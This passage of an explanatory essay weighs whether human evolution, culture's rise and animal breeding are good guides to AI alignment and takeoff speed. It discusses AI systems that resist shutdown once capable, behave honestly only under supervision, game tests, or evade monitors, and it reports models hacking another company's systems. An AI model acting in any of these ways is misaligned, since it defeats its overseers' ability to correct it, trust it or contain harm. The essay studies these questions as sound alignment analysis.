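Sotala also doubts that contraception marks a break with the past. People limited the size of their families long before it existed, including by infanticide. Most still want to have sex, have children and look after them, which are the drives that selection gave them. But old drives can produce new behaviour. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are presumably ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only after people understood the disease. An AI could similarly keep every drive it had in training and still do things that nobody saw it do there. Sotala accepts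 this, and denies only that the human record shows a trained system will usually depart far from what it was trained to do.

### Are humans a success story?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, accepts that selection has a target and argues that humans have hit it. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. (The "sharp left turn" is Soares's term for a sudden, broad gain in an AI's abilities that its alignment does not survive.) Cannell says that if intelligence regularly broke the link between what creatures want and how well they reproduce, we might have found the ruins of intelligent species that stopped having young. He grants that we would not be here to notice if our own ancestors had stopped, but there is no sign that any other species did.

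Commenters replied that Cannell had misidentified what selection promotes. It promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total.

- Gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but every copy of it slightly reduces everyone's offspring.
- Gene B gives its carriers slightly fewer offspring than the others, but every copy slightly increases everyone's.

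A gene that spreads faster than its rivals will take over, even if it drives the species to extinction, and a gene that spreads more slowly will disappear, even if it would have made the species more numerous. So a large population is a poor measure of whether people are doing what selection favoured. Measured by reproduction relative to others, someone who could raise six children but chooses to raise one falls far short.

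Cannell answered that selection also acts on whole groups, and that humans have not scored zero on any reasonable measure, whereas an AI that wiped out humanity would. The commenters better explain how selection mostly works, but Cannell's second point has some merit, because humans are a strange example to use to show that a mismatch ends in total loss. Cheap and reliable contraception is only a few generations old, so the mismatch may yet turn out worse for our genes, but nobody can count that as evidence before it happens.

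Cannell's argument is weaker against the claim about wants. He says that some people, such as the old nobility with their bloodlines, consciously try to leave many descendants, but he grants that many people do not. An investor whose fund manager made her rich while secretly caring about something else would be pleased with the returns so far, but she would have good reason to worry about what the manager will do when that other goal conflicts with hers.

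### One training run or two?

Quintin Pope argues that the usual comparison matches up the wrong things. He says a genome corresponds to the code that sets up an AI's training, because both determine how the learner will learn. A brain stores what it learns in its connections, and a network stores it in its parameters. A person living today therefore has nearly the same genome as an ancient human but a new brain that has learned from supermarkets and films, rather than an ancient brain moved to a modern city.

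The worry about AI concerns one trained system that meets new situations. Pope says that the contrast between ancient and modern people is more like training one system on some data, training a fresh copy on quite different data, and finding that the two behave differently. We would expect this, since two systems with different training usually differ more from each other than one system's behavior varies across situations. The contrast therefore makes AI look less stable than it is.

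Pope explains the love of ice cream the same way. A child tastes ice cream, inborn reward circuits respond, and the child learns to seek out more. On this account, no old preference has generalised in a surprising way. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions. He admits that this is not easy, since developers often use learned reward functions and do not know exactly what those functions reward.

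That admission leaves room for a reply. The *IABIED Book Review* points out that in training on human feedback, the network that predicts people's ratings plays the part of the inborn reward circuits. Circuits that evolved to reward eating fruit also respond to sucralose, and the network may likewise give high ratings to answers quite unlike any that people rated. If it does, the language model will learn to produce those answers.

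This rescues only a limited part of the analogy. Developers can collect new ratings and retrain the rating network in far less time than the thousands of generations that selection needs. They also ask people directly about the behaviour they care about, while selection could act on reward circuits only through the number of descendants. The revived comparison is mostly a warning about badly judged rewards, which Pope already accepts.

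Many women who grew up before the contraceptive pill began taking it as adults, with the brains and most of the wants they already had, so they are an example of one system in a new situation. But nothing in their upbringing had trained them to value genetic fitness, so their example shows how existing wants respond to a new option rather than how training for one goal produces another.

Pope also argues that selection could not favour reward circuits that made ancestral humans value genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value. If the missing concept was the main cause of the human mismatch, AI lacks that cause, and the human case is to that extent weaker evidence about AI. Hubinger and colleagues had noticed the same difference in 2019. Early humans could not have learned that DNA existed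 from anything they saw or heard, so they would have needed an inborn model of it to care about it.

Understanding a goal is not enough to make anyone adopt it. Many evolutionary biologists use contraception even though they understand fitness. Pope can reply that nobody rewarded them for pursuing fitness once they understood it, while developers can reward an AI for acting on human values throughout its training. But Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the order in which a system learns may cause problems. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given the other parts it already has, so simpler abilities tend to come first. A system may therefore become good at pursuing proxies before it can connect them to the real objective. It is unclear whether later training would replace the proxies or just teach the system when to act as if they had been replaced.

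### How much can a genome say about a brain?

The most important difference between evolution and gradient descent is probably the size of what they adjust. Evolution can change a brain only by changing the genome from which it grows, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. Both sides of the debate accept this but draw opposite conclusions from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the figures in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is roughly the capacity of a CD, and a lot of it is repetitive junk. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Even if the genome described nothing but those connections, it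 would have one bit for about every 17,000 of them.

Selection also learns slowly. A bit is enough information to halve a set of possibilities, so if one offspring in eight survives to breed, its survival supplies roughly three bits about which genes work well. The supplement puts the total for our ancestors at a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts billions or trillions of parameters with every batch of text. One of the supplement's examples is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each they take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome. (If Pope is right that a genome corresponds to the training code, this compares a plan for a learner with a finished learner, and the brain's connections would be a fairer match for the parameters.)

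In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the difference ruins the analogy. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. They argue that selection has only coarse control over an animal's motives, because a genome contains nothing that the animal learns during its life. They compare evolution to designing a procedure that then trains a network. It would not be surprising if that network picked up habits the designer had not foreseen, but they think this is little evidence about how well people can predict a network they train directly, when they know both the objective and the data.

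They think learning within a lifetime is a closer match for gradient descent, because it too changes the connections that produce behaviour. If you raise someone in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, they write, you can be fairly sure that the person will think so too. In such a case you do get what you train for. (How far upbringing resembles AI training is a large question of its own.)

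Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the small genome is one reason people are as nice as they are. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. Instructions for faking friendship on every occasion would have been far too long for the genome, and real friendliness was simpler to encode. People also had to appear honest long before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe, and a genuine dislike of lying was a simple way to achieve this.

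A network with hundreds of billions of parameters has much more room to store a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so a simple trait that covers them all is less necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions, but they think it searches a far wider range of solutions than natural selection did. They think even an AI trained by gradient descent in the exact conditions of our ancestors would probably not acquire our values. They add that most evolved animals did not acquire them either, and give the example of lions, which routinely kill the cubs of other lions.

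Training on human writing does not reassure them, because a network can predict what a friendly person will say without being friendly, just as you can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, gives a related reason. One person can guess that another's stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing their own. An AI has no toes or pain nerves, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself.

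The two sides are partly answering different questions. Barnett and colleagues ask how precisely training can shape a system, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask which of the many systems that do equally well in training will emerge. In the red-door example, precise control doesn't help if every door in training is red. Gradient descent can adjust every parameter in the agent, but the training data give no basis for favoring one aim over the other. If the developers do vary the doors, though, gradient descent can use the extra information much more fully than natural selection could.

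The supplement also creates a difficulty for chapter 4. If the small genome explains why humans became friendly, it may also explain why they do not care about fitness. Hubinger and colleagues suggested this in 2019, reasoning that an inborn model of DNA would have taken up a lot of space in the genome, while a liking for food takes up very little. Someone who says that human friendliness is no evidence about AI, because the genome was small, should also count human indifference to fitness as weaker evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that simple proxies and ambiguous training data remain a problem without a small genome. That is a good answer, but it rests on a general argument about training, which evolution only illustrates.

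It is also unclear how much weaker the pressure towards simplicity is in gradient descent than in evolution. Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data, even without an added penalty for complexity. Pope sees no particular reason to expect evolution and gradient descent to differ in how much they favour simplicity if both trained the same kind of network. So the claim that gradient descent lacks the pressure that made people honest is a guess about how strong that pressure is, and more evidence could change it.

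### What would settle the dispute about the genome?

Barnett and colleagues complain that the book makes no predictions testable on existing systems. The argument about the genome does imply some, though Yudkowsky and Soares propose no experiment in the supplement.

Suppose researchers trained two groups of networks on the same tasks and rewarded honest answers wherever a checker could catch a lie. In one group, gradient descent would adjust every parameter. In the other, training could change only a short code, from which a fixed procedure would generate all the parameters, roughly as a genome guides the growth of a brain. Both groups would then face new situations where lying would be advantageous and no checker could detect it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the networks generated from a short code should stay honest more often. If the directly trained networks were at least as honest,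 that would favour Barnett and colleagues.

Both groups would have to do equally well in training, or the result might only reflect a difference in skill. They would also have to be trained without human writing, because otherwise they might stay honest by imitating honest people, regardless of the size of the code. They must not be able to tell that they were being tested.

A simpler experiment would compare small and large networks given the same training. If the supplement is right, larger networks should more easily learn to be honest only under supervision, because they have more room for separate patterns. If the largest networks were instead the most consistently honest when nobody could check, that would count against the supplement.

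The claim that behaviour is predictable needs to be tested separately. People who know a system's objective and training data could record predictions of how it will behave in unfamiliar situations before anyone runs it. Reliable predictions would support Barnett and colleagues. Frequent errors would support the book, especially if they involved capable systems in situations where the training data didn't settle how to behave.

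Ordinary good behaviour by a chatbot is harder to interpret. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendly words reveal little about its inner state, because its developers trained it until it said such things. Barnett and colleagues respond that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should think so without specific evidence.

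They are right that a mere possibility isn't a reason for suspicion. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a great deal about people and have eaten many cookies without being harmed. We know much less about what goes on inside AI systems, so we need separate evidence to trust chatbots. Millions of conversations in situations that training never covered provide some evidence. They would provide better evidence if the system could have gained something by behaving badly in more of them.

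### How unlikely is a good match?

Even if all the objections failed, human evolution could not show that a good match is extremely unlikely, because it is one case that both sides can explain. Suppose, generously, that the human mismatch was certain if good matches are rare and had a probability of 50 percent if they are common. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which would take someone from even odds to about 67 percent confidence that good matches are rare. Reaching 99 percent would require a ratio of 99. Yudkowsky and Soares must get the rest of their confidence from other arguments, mainly the counting argument that values people could live with are a tiny fraction of all possible values. The strength of that argument does not depend on human evolution.

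The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), objects that the reasoning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also apply to our descendants, whom selection and training of various kinds, including cultural change, will change too. If nobody can predict what creatures will want after such a process, we cannot predict what our descendants will want, and we should expect them to kill anyone weaker than themselves. Few people accept that conclusion. Hanson thinks that past training is some guide to later wants, and that there may be a long period in which people can react to an AI's behaviour and reward what they like.

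A commenter replied with a comparison to engines. Most ways of putting iron together do not make a working engine, and random changes to the blueprint will ruin one, but knowledgeable engineers can still improve the design. In the same way, people who love life may deliberately pass that love on. The reply works for descendants whom people raise with care. But AI developers are also trying to choose the outcome, so the reply answers Hanson only if they know too little to make much difference, which is what the argument was meant to show.

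Many people care a lot about having children, which looks like a fairly good match with what selection favoured. Soares replies in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that small mismatches are likely to grow when a system leaves its training conditions and pursues its ends very hard. Loving one's children has so far gone together with passing on one's genes, but a powerful enough technology could let children give up their genomes. Parents would probably go on loving them, and most would choose the children over the genes.

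The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this concern has real force, but he worries less than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that developers do not need to build systems whose long-term goals we would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. This applies especially to AI of intermediate ability, which he considers the most important kind for today's researchers to make safe. An AI that does its assigned work, accepts correction and has no large ambitions might be safe even if its tastes are a little strange.

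Human evolution is a poor guide to whether developers can build an AI that accepts correction from them. Our ancestors had no designer, so natural selection never favored accepting correction from one.

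## Does the rise of human culture show that AI abilities will jump?

People also use human evolution to argue about how suddenly AI will improve. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor several million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. Nate Soares expects a similar leap in AI, which he calls the "sharp left turn", and thinks alignment will not keep up.

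In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares guesses that some team will eventually train an AI that works well far outside the situations it was trained on. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. It probably would not need training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection favouring good rocket engineers for many generations. As evidence that the change could be sudden, he notes that the curves for measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight bent sharply upwards when humans appeared, since our machines far outperform other animals.

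Soares has a separate reason for thinking that alignment would lag behind. Many different tasks require accurate thinking and good planning, so training on almost anything helps a system develop those skills. He sees nothing comparable that would lead a system to the goals its developers prefer. He imagines a team whose AI follows instructions, answers moral questions correctly and lets certain people remove it from a game. Once the system becomes much more capable, it recognizes that being shut down would interfere with whatever it is pursuing, and it no longer accepts shutdown, despite having been trained to.

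He adds that he is not talking about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and then uses its improved abilities to redesign itself again. That is one way a sharp left turn could happen, but humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

Soares knew that critics would credit culture for the jump in human abilities, but he chose not to argue the point. The following year, Quintin Pope argued in detail that culture explains the jump.

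### Why culture outpaced genes

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, starts from the premise that animals learn throughout their lives and lose everything they learned when they die. Only a slight change in which genes are common carries over to the next generation. Humans go through the same cycle, except that they pass some of their knowledge to the young, who can then start from a better position.

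This makes a large difference because brains learn much faster than genomes change. Suppose that a brain makes only two updates a second and that a generation lasts just 20 years. One person's brain then makes this many updates per generation:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Pope gives a figure of about 1.2 billion learning updates over 20 years, a period in which selection adjusts the genome once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture permanently, culture gets about 120,000 updates for every one that selection makes. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

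This estimate is rough, and the share that people pass on is an assumption. The calculation also assumes that an update to a brain is worth at least as much as an update to the genome, and Pope thinks it is probably worth more. But the conclusion would hold even if these assumptions were quite badly wrong. If people passed on only one part in 100 million, culture would still be about 12 times faster.

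On this account, individual brains improved smoothly as they grew larger or more efficient, but the rate of progress jumped because learning began to accumulate instead of disappearing when people died.

### Does AI training have a similar reserve?

For AI abilities to jump for the same reason, AI training would have to discard learning on a similar scale. As Pope describes it, developers would train a model from scratch for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the training procedure, and start again. If the models then found a way to pass on what they had learned, progress would suddenly speed up.

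Nobody trains AI this way, because it would be a huge waste of money. The best known way to get a capable model from a fixed amount of computing is to put most of it into one large training run. Developers experiment with the design and settings first, but Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing to tune GPT-4, its leading model at the time, as it used in the final run. If he is right, moving all of the computing used for tuning into the final run would have less than doubled the computing used in that run.

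Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which looks a little like a generation dying. However, each leading model uses several times as much computing as the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one-ninth, of the newest model's computing. Reusing all of it perfectly would add about 11 percent, which is useful but tiny next to a factor of 100,000.

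Pope also mentions experiments with nested training, in which one process adjusts how another learns. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computing in the inner process as in the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process. He considers a computing gap of several orders of magnitude between the two processes implausible, let alone a billionfold gap.

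Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks that current AI does waste a lot of learning. If you explain something new to GPT-4, the explanation is lost when you open a new conversation, whereas a person would remember it. This is a good objection because the loss closely resembles the loss of learning at death in Pope's own account. It gives some reason to expect faster progress once models can keep what they learn on the job. But we can't infer from it how much faster, and some of that learning already survives in the code and documents that models produce, which later models can read.

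### The exploding cars

Pope's main claim is that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of how fast AI will progress, even as an illustration. This is an example of screening off, which he explains with an invented car company.

Imagine engineers who want to build very reliable cars. Someone warns that their prototypes may start to explode when they scale them up. None has ever exploded, but cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers investigate and find that EVO-Inc. used armed landmines as hubcaps. Their own cars have no landmines, so EVO-Inc.'s explosions give them no reason to expect the same from their own. They may still have to stop a fuel tank from catching fire in a crash, but studying EVO-Inc.'s cars won't help them do that. It might even lead them to put armour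 between the driver and the wheels, which would do nothing to prevent a fuel fire.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that we would learn something from EVO-Inc. He argues that if a major corporation had come to dominate the market while fitting landmines to its cars, we should trust corporations less to notice obvious dangers. This is true, but because natural selection is not a corporation, its failures are no guide to the judgement of human managers, as Pope pointed out in his answer.

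The example works because the engineers have inspected the cars and found the landmines. Pope's argument requires similar confidence about what happened to our ancestors, which Kulveit thinks is unjustified.

### Was lost learning really the bottleneck?

Kulveit calls Pope's version of history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals had ways to pass on information without genes long before human culture. Parents teach and the young imitate, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. In monkeys, about 10 percent of the nerve cells in certain brain areas respond both when the animal performs a hand action and when it sees another do so. Kulveit finds it odd that our ancestors would have missed such a large gain if copying others was so valuable and the equipment for it already existed.

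One commenter replied that these channels are far weaker than speech. Imitation can teach an animal how to do something without teaching it why the action works, and inheriting a dam doesn't teach an animal to build one. The commenter suggested that Pope need only claim that other animals don't improve on what they inherit, generation after generation. This seems a fair repair, but it changes the explanation, because the bottleneck may then have been the ability to build on knowledge rather than to transmit it.

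Kulveit suggests other possible causes, including fire, symbolic communication and large-scale cooperation. He also warns against inferring the cause from people today. Human children are unusually good at learning from others, but genes have been adapting to culture for about ten thousand generations, so this talent may be a result of culture rather than its cause. Similarly, he notes, the gentleness of Chihuahuas compared with wolves does not mean that their wild ancestors had a latent gentleness.

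He then imagines a world in which anyone who repeats a particular 128-bit string gains a spell that gives them a large advantage. People there could have had the ability to copy strings for ages without gaining anything from it until somebody stumbled on the right one. If culture began with a similar lucky find, a jump would not require an enormous backlog of wasted learning, and something like it might happen in AI. Kulveit does not claim that it will, and he shares Pope's scepticism about other strong conclusions from human evolution, but he argues that we understand the rise of culture too poorly to rule this one out.

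Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested another explanation for the leap. Natural selection may have favoured human-like intelligence only weakly until recently, and then strongly. Abilities would then seem to have jumped when viewed over the whole history of life, even if they grew steadily once selection strongly favoured them. He does not expect the same jump in AI, because developers try to make their systems useful all along. This would also weaken Soares's inference, though for a different reason from Pope's. But Christiano's explanation also needs more evidence, because developers can change what they train for and it is hard to say when selection for intelligence became strong.

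### How much is the human leap worth as evidence?

Mowshowitz thinks that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes, because we understand many past events quite well and their exact mechanisms rarely carry over to AI. Pope replied that most pairs of facts are irrelevant to each other, such as the pattern of dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear weapons. He accepts comparisons between brains and neural networks because he thinks similar causes play similar roles in both.

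Pope's standard is less strict than Mowshowitz suggests, since a past case still counts as evidence when part of its mechanism carries over to AI. But the standard is easy to misuse, because a critic can always name some cause unique to a historical event without showing that it explains the whole outcome.

Mowshowitz has a cleverer objection. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, we would surely have thought a leap in AI less likely. By the rules of probability, if seeing no human leap would lower our confidence, then seeing one must raise it, so the human leap is evidence for a leap in AI.

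Pope answered that such a world is close to impossible given how learning works. This makes the human leap weaker evidence for an AI leap, but still some evidence. Suppose someone gives an AI leap a 30 percent probability and would lower that to 10 percent on learning that humans had developed gradually (these figures are invented). If they were already 98 percent sure that creatures with culture would leap, learning that humans did leap raises their estimate to (0.30 − 0.02 × 0.10) / 0.98, or 30.4 percent. If they were only 70 percent sure, their estimate rises to (0.30 − 0.30 × 0.10) / 0.70, or about 39 percent.

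So Mowshowitz is right that "no evidence" is too strong, and Pope is right that the evidence could be negligible. Which of these figures is closer to the truth depends on how well culture explains the leap. Kulveit's doubts are a good reason to stay some way below 98 percent.

### Fast progress without the evolutionary argument

Pope does not rule out very fast progress, and he names two ways it could happen. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they could seek out new training data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists can.

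Mowshowitz replies that this repeats what happened with humans. He compares AI that improves AI to people working out how to teach other people, and AI that gathers its own training data to parents and teachers preparing lessons. If a system could do a human researcher's work, run at computer speed and work as many copies in parallel, he sees no reason research wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude. He thinks AI might gradually speed up the work for years, followed by months in which people are mostly not involved.

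Pope sees little resemblance between AI research and the rise of human culture, and a moderate one for training data. He doesn't expect either to produce as large a relative jump as culture did, because neither would release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than its predecessor. He also expects gains to depend on new data in each field, so a system good at programming would not suddenly become good at biology. Developers could meanwhile run experiments on each improvement. Mowshowitz answers that experiments on weaker systems help only if their results still apply to stronger ones, which people disagree about.

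In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, gives a better argument for the worry, one that does not depend on what happened to our ancestors. He considers an AI that could generate new ideas, select the good ones, and build on them without people. Human science works this way, and so does AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. A system that did this across many fields could move far beyond its training data and face choices that its developers never prepared it for.

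Selection is probably the hardest of the three. Pope illustrates the difficulty with a procedure in which a model trained on some data produces many new samples, a checker scores them, and the next model is trained on those that score highly. Repeating this improves the models for as long as the checker scores better work higher. The rules of chess always identify the winner, and software can check a formal mathematical proof. But there is no easy and reliable way to check scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies, so in most fields the scores eventually stop tracking quality and the improvement ends.

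AI research falls somewhere between chess and military strategy in how easily results can be scored. A computer can easily measure whether a new training method reduces the loss, but it is much harder to score whether a line of research is worth two years of work.

Byrnes also considers the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. He reconciles the two claims partly by pointing to how much autonomy each side assumes the AI has. There is more reason for optimism if people supervise the AI and choose what it learns from than if it learns and invents things largely on its own. He ends up mostly pessimistic.

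### How much AI research does AI do?

Evidence on these feedback loops has grown quickly, though most of it comes from AI companies. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning and proposes tracking other measures, such as the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital.

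In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that the index uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. In August it led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

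The index counts tasks that have crossed a line, so if many were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have produced the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. The ratings are also open to question. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

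The effect on speed has been smaller. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. Even this is uncertain. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers about such things from staff surveys.

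A standard formula explains how AI can do so much of the work without doubling the pace. The Decoder, in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), reports that people checking code have become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this with Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

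1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose the shares in Anthropic's index were shares of the time a project takes, which they may not be. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. If the 90 percent that Claude leads or helps with went twice as fast, the project would go about 1.8 times as fast.

By the same formula, progress could speed up sharply later. If AI made 90 percent of the work practically instant, research would be ten times as fast, and at 99 percent it would be a hundred times as fast. Steady automation of the last few tasks could therefore speed up research suddenly, unless a shortage of chips or energy became the new bottleneck. METR makes the related point in its review that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

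The index supports Pope and Mowshowitz's shared view that AI can contribute to its own development. It gives little support to Soares's inference from human evolution, because our ancestors did not redesign their brains. A speed-up of less than twofold is some evidence against a leap already under way, but weak evidence about what happens when AI needs less human help. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

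Some people think the pace of AI progress has already changed. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026), a forum post, uses a score that combines many benchmarks to argue that Anthropic advanced unusually far in the two months before Claude Mythos Preview. The post reasonably asks whether this is the start of a faster trend, but one model is not enough evidence to tell. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a single large step may be followed by smaller ones.

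### Is alignment keeping up?

Even very fast progress would not be a sharp left turn in Soares's sense if models stayed aligned throughout. Pope listed eight techniques for aligning models and eleven recent advances in ability, and expected none of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the techniques. For example, training on human feedback should still work after developers change how they balance a model's size against the amount of data. He expected some interference, but thought ordinary engineering could fix it. He was more worried about models that repeatedly refine their own training data, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture.

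Mowshowitz counts this as a little evidence, because the techniques could have failed but did not. But all the models Pope considered had roughly similar abilities, and the worry is about much more capable ones. Soares likewise said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. He admitted that this makes his view inconvenient to test, since sceptics may see no decisive evidence until it is too late.

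Pope wrote that developers would repeat evolution's mistake only if they let a powerful learning process run with no supervision at all. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Natural selection involved no such supervision. But the figure does not include harmful actions that the monitor failed to recognise, and those matter most if the agents become more capable than the monitor.

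Supervision has also failed at OpenAI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This supports Soares's view that capable systems can do serious harm that their developers did not intend. It does not show that a leap in ability destroyed previously sound alignment, and OpenAI was still able to stop and respond.

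Pope proposed a more direct test. Researchers could pick an alignment technique and an advance in ability at random, combine them, and measure whether the technique becomes less effective. If the loss of effectiveness grew as models became more capable, that would support Soares's view, whatever caused the rise of human culture. If the loss stayed small across several generations of models, including ones that do much of their own research, that would strengthen the case for Pope's optimism.

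## Are animal breeding and human learning better comparisons?

Nobody directed natural selection, whereas AI developers choose what their systems learn from and what earns a reward. Many people who reject the argument from evolution therefore prefer a different biological comparison. Some compare AI training to animal breeding, where people also do the choosing. Others, including Pope, compare it to learning within a single brain. Optimists tend to like both comparisons, although Steven Byrnes has used human learning to argue for concern about AI.

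### Breeding for friendliness

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape it. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better one. If humans were bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely be both, across the range of behaviour we see in humans today. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond human level.

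A breeder controls the animals' surroundings and which of them reproduce. A developer likewise controls the text and tasks a model is trained on and how its answers are scored. In an earlier exchange, Christiano pointed out that even a developer using simple methods would separate the intended goal from the things that usually accompany it, as with the many-coloured doors, and would include cases where the system appears to be unwatched. He also thought that docility was easier to breed for than devotion to a precise and complicated goal.

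Dogs are the main evidence for the breeding comparison. No breeder wanted dogs to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, so it would be strange to judge them by that standard. Dogs have turned out well by the standard breeders did apply. They are far easier to live with than wolves, and advocates of the comparison say that most of the breeds prone to attacking people were bred for aggression.

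It's less clear how a dog would behave if it were much more intelligent, as advocates of the comparison themselves point out. A brilliant dog that adored its owners might decide to create better owners, who never went to work and always wanted to play. It would still have the affection that people bred into it, but we would not like what it did. The advocates answer that breeders who raised intelligence gradually would have many generations to notice such tendencies and breed them out.

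That may be right, but dogs provide no evidence for it, because nobody has ever bred an animal that could outwit the breeder. Christiano answers that the overseer need not be much less capable than the system in training, because developers could use one AI system to help supervise the training of a slightly better one, then repeat the process. This might work, but dog breeding can't show whether it would, because that depends on facts about AI systems.

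### Cannibal beetles and bullying hens

Breeding sometimes goes wrong even when the breeder is much cleverer than the animal. In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue by Zack Davis, an optimist called Simplicia claims that selective breeding basically works, and that if people bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, the dogs would stay roughly loyal as they became smarter than us. A pessimist called Doomimir replies with two examples of breeding going wrong, one in insects and one in hens.

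The insect example comes from the biologist Michael Wade's experiments on flour beetles in the 1970s. In one line, he founded each new generation from the populations with the fewest adults. According to Doomimir, this produced beetles that ate larvae, though one might have expected beetles that held back from breeding.

In the hen example, breeders pick the birds that lay the most eggs in a shared coop and get more aggressive birds, which make their neighbours less productive. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir addressed this problem by housing related hens together and selecting whole groups by their combined results. Later generations died less often and laid more eggs.

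Both failures happened because the number the breeder measured could change in more than one way. A population can stay small because its adults lay fewer eggs or because they eat the young. A hen can outproduce her neighbours by laying more eggs or by pecking them until they lay fewer. Selection favours whichever change is easiest to make from the variation already present. Muir's method worked because a hen that bullied the others now lowered her own group's score. Cotra's coding model took a similar shortcut by writing programs that handled only the test cases.

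Simplicia accepts both examples. She says that they surprise only a breeder who has not thought carefully about what is being selected, and that responsible use of training looks like a difficult engineering problem rather than a hopeless one. She then argues that developers have an advantage over breeders because they can provide much denser feedback. A hen's laying record is one number that takes months to collect. When a language model trains on a passage of 1,000 words, it gets about 1,000 corrections, and each can affect every parameter. Breeders must also work with traits that some animals already have. Nobody could breed a dog to speak fluent English, but developers routinely start with a network of random parameters and train it to write fluent English.

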